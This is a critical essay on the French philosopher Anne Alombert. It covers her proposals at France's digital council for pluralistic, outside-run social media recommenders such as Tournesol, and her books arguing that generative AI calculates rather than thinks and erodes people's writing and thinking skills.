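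She wants many such systems. A university, a newspaper, a political party or a group of jazz musicians could each run one and publish its criteria. Users would choose or switch between them as they do between *Le Figaro*, a conservative newspaper, and *L'Humanité*, a communist one. They would know who was recommending a video and why, which they currently do not. She compares this to public broadcasting, which made room for programmes that advertisers would not have paid for, except that citizens would choose instead of the state.

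Her main evidence that this is possible is Tournesol, an association that already recommends videos based on its contributors' evaluations. She also mentions a prototype called YouChoose and the social networks Bluesky and Mastodon, where users can configure their feeds. The proposal uses Tournesol to show that people can build such a system, but does not depend on its survival. Alombert gives no figures for how many people use Tournesol or how good its recommendations are.

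Tournesol also has a technical limit, which the council had explained a month earlier in CNNum's *Cultiver la richesse des réseaux* (2024). This was a contribution to the États généraux de l'information, a national consultation on news and information that had heard evidence from Alombert and Toledano. Tournesol offers a browser plugin that changes how a page looks on the user's own computer, and a platform's terms of use can restrict plugins of this kind. The council therefore set out five ways of opening a network, each of which can be tried separately:

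1. The network itself offers a choice of feeds and moderation settings.
2. The law protects browser plugins like Tournesol's.
3. Outside software, known as middleware, sits between the network and the user and does the recommending or moderating.
4. Outside developers build complete apps for the network, as they did for Twitter and Reddit until those companies raised their prices for access.
5. The law gives outside services a right of access to the network's resources, which the council calls *dégroupage*, or unbundling.

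Alombert's proposal needs the last of these if it is to reach most users. Her precedent is telephony, where France Télécom owned the copper lines into people's homes and regulators had to fight to make it open them to competitors. She also argues on legal grounds that, since the networks deny being publishers, they have no right to impose an editorial line through their algorithms.

### Objections to the proposal

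Alombert answers the objection that users can simply follow accounts they trust by saying that a network buries those accounts' posts under other material. She concedes that new recommenders could copy the old methods, and wants governments to penalise those that do and to fund non-profit ones. Companies that lose revenue might receive compensation.

Alombert says that the people who evaluate content would have no reason to maximise engagement, since they neither own networks nor run for office. Yet she has just listed political parties and media companies among the groups that could run a system, and both want as much attention as they can get. A party could also ask its activists to rate its opponents' videos as unreliable. Publishing the criteria would not prevent this, though it might make it easier to spot.

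Participation is another problem. Alombert and her co-authors noted in 2021 that only a tiny share of the population contributes to sites like Wikipedia. If the same were true here, small, committed groups would decide what many others see. That could still be better than the present system, but it would fall short of recommendation by "citizens".

The comparison with telephone lines is also weaker than it looks. A competitor that used France Télécom's copper lines carried its own customers' calls, but a service that connects to a social network may also need data about people who aren't its customers. Cambridge Analytica obtained its Facebook data through an outside app. The council does make privacy protection a condition of opening the networks.

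It also acknowledges that somebody has to provide the money or time, whether by watching more advertising, giving up free time or buying a subscription. It says outside firms could compete to offer services that the networks neglect, citing X, which had fewer than 100 moderators for French. But it gives no estimate of the cost, and proposes that a trusted body study how digital companies make money from other people's content.

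I think the modest version of the proposal is the strongest. Requiring the largest networks to offer several feeds, at least one of them run by an outside group, would test whether people want the choice before anyone rebuilds the whole system.

### What followed

The attention report reached parliament within two weeks. On 25 January 2022 the deputy Bernard Perrut submitted a written question, *Limitation des effets néfastes de la course à la captation de l'attention*, which repeats a phrase from the council's press release about putting technology at the service of "psychic, social and environmental" attention. The government replied in May that the report examined how the attention economy works and identified ways to reduce its effects. It then pointed to a law of 2 March 2022 on parental controls and to the Digital Services Act, the EU regulation on online platforms. It did not credit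 the report with either, and the European Commission had proposed the regulation in December 2020, before Alombert joined the council. Parental controls are also the kind of measure she later criticised, since they act on users and leave the platforms unchanged.

The Digital Services Act goes part of the way towards her proposal. Large networks must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and the Commission can make them change recommendation systems that create serious risks. But the Act does not require them to accept outside recommenders. Alombert called such a requirement the one legal step still to take, which understates how large a step it is.

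Officials continued to use the council's work. In June 2025, Babinet gave evidence to the National Assembly's inquiry into TikTok's effects on minors, and the council's note for the hearing (CNNum, 2025) refers to both the attention report and Alombert's 2024 note. That September, the French Treasury adapted a table from the attention report in a paper on the digital economy (Direction générale du Trésor, 2025). The council's work influenced how officials describe the problem, but there is no comparable sign that it changed the law.

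### The end of the council

By then the government had decided to replace the council. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced the change on 12 June 2025 at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, according to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*. The trade site FrenchWeb, in an article summarised by Ground News, wrote that the old council was formally independent but fragile in practice.

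A decree published on 4 September turned the Conseil national du numérique into the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, known as CIANum. Legally, it amended the old council's founding decree, but almost all the members changed. Anne Bouverot and Guillaume Poupard now chair the council, and its members include the AI researcher François Chollet. Alombert is not on CIANum's published list of members. The senator Patrick Chaize is the only person from the group appointed in 2021 who is, so her absence is little evidence of what the government thought of her work.

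She still sits on the scientific and foresight committee of the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), the French data protection authority. The CNIL can investigate and fine companies, but the committee only gives advice.

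## Books on digital technology and artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

While she sat on the council, Alombert began to write short books for a general readership. The Paris press Allia published the first, *Schizophrénie numérique*, in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then she has written mostly about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound on request. *Le capital que je ne suis pas !* followed in 2024 and *De la bêtise artificielle* in 2025.

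In these books and related articles, she claims that such systems calculate but do not think, and that people who hand over their writing and thinking to them lose the ability to do either. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. A pocket calculator, for example, doesn't think, but it may still leave people worse at arithmetic.

### *Schizophrénie numérique*

Alombert uses "schizophrenia" in the title as a metaphor, not a medical diagnosis. Han (2025), in *Digital Schizophrenia & Other Essays by Anne Alombert*, takes it to mean a split in how people talk about AI: enthusiasts expect machines to surpass humanity, while opponents reject them as an affront to human life. K. Verlag, which published Alombert's *Digital Schizophrenia & Other Essays* in English in September 2026, instead contrasts the celebration of "intelligent machines" with research on the harm that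 screens do. K. Verlag's reading fits the French subtitle better, since the subtitle refers to a "crisis of the mind" in the age of new technologies. The metaphor is loose either way, because schizophrenia is not a split personality.

Alombert asks what AI does to people instead of what it is. Her approach depends on an unusual account of the mind, because she holds that the mind "is simply not a thing at all". She thinks of it as a process that takes place between people, through language, books and now networks, and the brain is only one part of it. On this view, a company that designs a network can change how people think as well as what they think about.

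One of Alombert's main examples is "captology", the study of how computers can persuade, which the psychologist B. J. Fogg founded. She returned to it in her July 2025 article *Pharmacologie de l' « intelligence artificielle »*, where she discusses infinite scrolling, a feature that Aza Raskin created. Infinite scrolling loads new posts as the user scrolls, which removes the chance to stop at the bottom of a page. Alombert connects such designs with attention spread over many tasks at once, which the media theorist Katherine Hayles calls hyperattention. She doesn't consider hyperattention harmful in itself, but thinks it can encourage attention disorders.

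Her best evidence about the platforms comes from a test that the Center for Countering Digital Hate published in 2022. Testers opened TikTok accounts as 13-year-old girls and paused for a few seconds on posts about body image and mental health. Two minutes later they were receiving videos related to suicide. The test is more convincing than the same group's figures on climate sceptics because it shows what the algorithm recommended to a new account, though it doesn't show how often real teenagers see such videos.

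The English edition collects five essays. In one, Alombert lists what users of generative AI don't see in a chat window, including the electricity it uses and the Kenyan workers who sorted data for less than two dollars an hour. Han is sympathetic and adds a point Alombert leaves out, that the wish to manage uncertain minds is older than computers. A century ago, the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that the press should correct the public's mistaken pictures of the world. In France, the book led to radio invitations for Alombert, including a discussion on RFI in May 2023 with Daniel Andler, a philosopher of cognitive science.

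### "Digital automata"

Université Paris 8 lists four articles by Alombert on ChatGPT for April 2023. One of them, *Comment penser ChatGPT ?* ("How should we think about ChatGPT?"), appeared on the council's website. In the title of another, she asked whether ChatGPT was intelligence or "artificial stupidity". In June she went further in the newspaper *L'Humanité*, under a headline that began "There is no artificial intelligence". She proposed the term "digital automata" (*automates numériques*) to break with the language of advertising.

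Alombert gives her reasons at greater length in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), an essay for the online review *La Vie des idées*. She relies on Simondon's attack on the myth of the robot and on Canguilhem's 1980 lecture. Canguilhem accepted that scientists may find it useful to model a brain as a computer, but he objected when advertisers turned the model into a slogan, because talk of a "conscious machine" hides the people who make the decisions. The word "learning" has a similar effect today. Saying that a model "learns" from everything online makes it sound like a student in a library, and fewer people ask whether the company should pay those who wrote the texts.

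Her new term also has problems. In ordinary speech, an automaton repeats a fixed routine, which poorly describes software that can write a program, test it and rewrite it for hours. She has not kept to the term either, since most of her later titles use "AI", sometimes in inverted commas, as does the name of the HERMES programme she co-directs.

In 2024 Alombert published an article in the journal *Philosophy Today* on "noetic proletarianization". The phrase extends Stiegler's idea of lost know-how to thinking ("noetic" comes from the Greek word for mind). Alombert later explained that with ChatGPT, the skill that passes into the machine is knowing how to write. Someone who writes a letter draws on memories that nobody else has and imagines the person who will read it. A language model replaces both with a calculation over other people's texts. If the writer stops practising, the skill does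 not come back by itself.

### *Le capital que je ne suis pas !*

Alombert wrote her next book, whose title means "The capital that I am not!", with the economist Gaël Giraud. Fayard published it in 2024. In its subtitle, the two call for putting the economy and digital technology at the service of the future. Alombert says "we" when she recalls the book's proposals. The idea that people are losing the skill of expression is presumably hers, since it continues her own articles. But she also cites the book for its economic and environmental points, without separating her part from Giraud's.

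They ask who profits from knowledge that many people made. A year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, investors valued the company at more than 80 billion dollars. Citing the book, Alombert attributes this value to the private data of OpenAI's users and to a shared culture that the company had turned into capital. She also cites it on data centres, which need large amounts of electricity and water. Companies sometimes build them in dry regions, as Meta has in Spain and Google in Uruguay.

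The main remedy she recalls is a common fund that generative AI companies would pay into, and that would finance good content, platforms like Wikipedia and recommendation algorithms like Tournesol's. She prefers a fund under democratic control because paying each author separately would be complicated. France has a rough precedent in its levy on phones and hard disks, which compensates artists for private copying and pays for some cultural events. That levy is based on the device's storage capacity. When Alombert described the fund in 2026, she named neither a base nor a rate. The base matters because a charge on profits would raise nothing from a company that runs at a loss.

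Adrien Tallent reviewed the book for the journal *Esprit*. Its authors discussed their work together in February 2026 in Alombert, Giraud and Pontoizeau's *Entretien avec Anne Alombert et Gaël Giraud*.

### *De la bêtise artificielle*

Much of the third book's argument already appears in the essay for *La Vie des idées*. Alombert finds two dangers in Plato's story about writing besides the loss of memory. A culture that repeats texts by heart stops renewing itself, and sophists, who recite speeches they have not understood, gain power over their listeners. She sees a modern version of all three dangers. People now hand over expression as well as memory to machines, language models reproduce whatever is most common in their data, and anyone can generate plausible falsehoods in bulk for fake accounts to spread.

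An obvious objection is that Greek culture did not become sterile when the alphabet spread, and we have Plato's dialogues because somebody wrote them down. One answer is that societies had a long time to get used to writing. Philippe Lemoine, an entrepreneur and essayist, makes this point in her defence in Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine's *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), a discussion of the book that also includes Henri Verdier, a former French ambassador for digital affairs. Nearly three thousand years passed between the first writing and Socrates's questions about it, whereas people had to start asking questions about ChatGPT within months.

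Allia published *De la bêtise artificielle* in autumn 2025. Citéphilo's *La bêtise artificielle* (2025), a notice for a talk that November, gives the thesis that artificial intelligence does not exist and that artificial stupidity characterises our time. By stupidity Alombert means a collective loss of meaning. She does not mean that the machines are stupid, because to her, asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent makes as little sense as asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. She attributes the loss of meaning partly to people's lost abilities and partly to the mass of empty text, music and images known as "AI slop".

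She expects the slop to make the models worse too, because companies will train new models on the output of old ones. She cites a 2024 article in *Nature* that found that quality declines when this training is repeated. However, developers can avoid much of the problem by keeping older human texts, filtering new texts and buying more human writing. Models have also continued to improve as machine-written text has spread.

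Her distinction between disinformation and distrust is more useful. Disinformation deceives people, as when someone believes a forged recording of a minister. People who distrust all recordings won't be fooled by that forgery, but they can't learn anything from a genuine recording either. Better detection of fakes would help people who are deceived, but might do nothing for those who have stopped believing recordings.

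Alombert also worries about companion chatbots, which she calls "anti-transitional objects" because they are permanently available and require nothing of the user. The psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott called a baby's comforter a "transitional object", and thought that it helps the baby to bear separation from its mother and so to form relationships. Eugenia Kuyda designed Replika, one of the best-known companion chatbots, after her best friend died, so that it would answer as he might have done. Alombert also recalls the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who found in the 1960s that people became attached to ELIZA, his very simple imitation of a therapist.

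She therefore wants regulators to stop chatbots from saying "I". The Digital Services Act already bans some deceptive designs on platforms, and she would extend the ban to chatbots' use of the first person singular. A chatbot could still offer a recipe, but could not say that it loves the dish. The rule would be easy to apply, but it may achieve less than she hopes because, as she says, everyone tends to treat objects as people. Many people do this even with cars, which don't speak. An experiment comparing a chatbot that says "I" with a version that doesn't could show how much the pronoun matters.

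Lemoine objected more generally that if every technique is a *pharmakon*, the title shouldn't mention only the poison. Alombert replied that algorithms in general can still be both remedy and poison, but that generative AI as the large companies now run it is "intrinsically toxic". She would prefer small, specialised models that run locally on controlled data. With colleagues she has helped to develop a tool that transcribes videos and lets researchers jump to where a given word is spoken. She also likes a project by the artist Judith Deschamps, who trained a language model on her conversations with older people, some of them ill, to help them tell their own stories. These are good examples, but speech recognition and language models owe much to the companies she wants to avoid, so her alternative is less separate from the industry than she suggests.

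When Lemoine and Verdier mentioned Anthropic's efforts to give its models good values, Alombert answered that societies would first have to agree on those values. In her view, a chatbot can follow its maker's principles perfectly and still be the wrong thing to sell to a teenager. She would rather companies studied side effects before release, as drug makers do.

In *Dialogue on Anne Alombert's Book with Marcello Vitali-Rosati*, Écritures numériques (2026) announced a public conversation about the book at a Montreal bookshop on 31 March 2026. Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux (2026) gather about twenty contributions from philosophy, mathematics, political science and the arts in *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*. The contributors include the mathematician Giuseppe Longo and Lê Nguyên Hoang of Tournesol (EUR ArTeC, 2026).

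### Whether the machines only calculate

Alombert's argument that machines do not think comes from Simondon. A pupil and a calculator both give 56 as the product of seven and eight, but the pupil remembers a multiplication table, while the calculator switches circuits in binary. We therefore cannot tell from the matching answers whether the same process produced them, and she says this also holds for sentences.

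Alombert finds support in Alan Turing's 1950 paper, which proposed that a machine should try to pass for a person in a written conversation. She points out that in the original game the machine takes the place of a man pretending to be a woman. She concludes that Turing foresaw machines that deceive rather than machines that think, and that he knew people would have to change the meaning of "think" to say that machines do it. She leaves out that Turing expected the meaning to change. He predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted.

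Lemoine asked Alombert how a model that predicts the next word differs from a meteorologist who forecasts a storm without knowing every law behind it. She replied that a forecast does not produce a storm, whereas a phone that suggests the end of a sentence changes what people write. If millions of people accept the suggestion, a common phrase becomes even more common. This is a good reason to worry about uniform language, but it does not settle whether the machine thinks, because it concerns what people do with the predictions.

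Simondon's distinction is about processes, but Alombert also makes a claim about what language models produce. She writes, as in her 2024 note for the council, that they always predict what is most probable and so cannot produce anything new. She concludes that their output cannot take part in the evolution of a culture.

In a discussion with colleagues, Alombert gave a new mathematical theorem as an example of the departures that change a culture. She added, admitting she was being provocative, that generative AI was not really innovative, because people could already do what ChatGPT does. But a machine that only calculates could still produce a new theorem, so her claim about generative AI needs separate support.

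Her argument for it treats "probable" as if it meant "common". A model estimates what is likely to come next given everything before it, and after two hundred lines of an unusual argument, the most likely next line may be one that nobody has ever written. Developers also train models by rewarding answers that pass a test, and a common answer that fails gets no reward. Her description fits better when someone asks for a birthday poem without further instructions.

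Alombert also holds that no intelligence is purely human, because people have always thought with tools, from cut flints onwards. She could therefore reply that "There is no artificial intelligence" means that there is no separate mind inside the machine, which is compatible with a person and a model reaching a new idea together. But this reply explains less as the person's contribution shrinks.

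### Whether people lose what they hand over

Alombert relies mainly on a preprint from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for her second claim. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. When people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it in a later session, their brains were still less engaged than those of people who had practised unaided.

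Alombert cites a magazine's summary of the study and writes of "cerebral atrophy". The experiment can't support that phrase, because scalp electrodes measure brain activity during a task, and people who do less of the work will naturally show less activity. Only 18 participants came back for the later session, the one that bears on lasting effects. By June 2026 she had conceded that the study might not be representative, but she still used it to argue that people who get used to ChatGPT find it hard to do without.

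She also mentions studies in which scientists who draft articles with ChatGPT begin to use words typical of ChatGPT more often. She combines this with the linguist Émile Benveniste's view that categories of language shape categories of thought, and concludes that everyone will end up writing, speaking and thinking like a chatbot. The change in vocabulary is plausible, but adopting new words does not necessarily change what a scientist thinks.

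Alombert also says that a technology's good or bad effects depend on how companies build it, not just on how people use it. With chatbots, though, use matters a good deal. A student who asks a chatbot for the finished homework hands over far more of the work than one who asks the same chatbot to explain an equation.

The brain recordings and the vocabulary studies do not settle her central claim, because putting less effort into a task is different from losing a skill. To test for proletarianisation, researchers could take people who already write well, have half of them use a chatbot for a year, and compare how both groups write without one. A second comparison some months later would show whether any lost skill returns with practice.

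Lemoine asked whether AI could help people who never learned to write well, for instance when their written style counts against them in a job application. Alombert agreed that it could, especially for people who struggle with a language, but said it would be better for societies to discriminate less. She also warned that free versions may not stay free. Her concession matters because people who never had the chance to acquire writing skills can't lose them by using AI, though it may discourage them from trying to learn.

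Her position is most persuasive for children. She thinks pupils should learn to write with a pencil and build an argument before they write prompts, just as they count on their fingers before they use a calculator. Verdier compared this to the French navy, whose officers begin their training on a sailing ship. He also pointed out that many students now load their course notes into a chatbot and have it coach them for exams. Alombert said teachers should encourage such active uses and mark original interpretation and group work instead of standard exercises, because nobody can automate what is singular and collective. But if a chatbot can produce unusual work on request, teachers won't be able to tell from its originality who did it, and they may have to ask students to explain it aloud.
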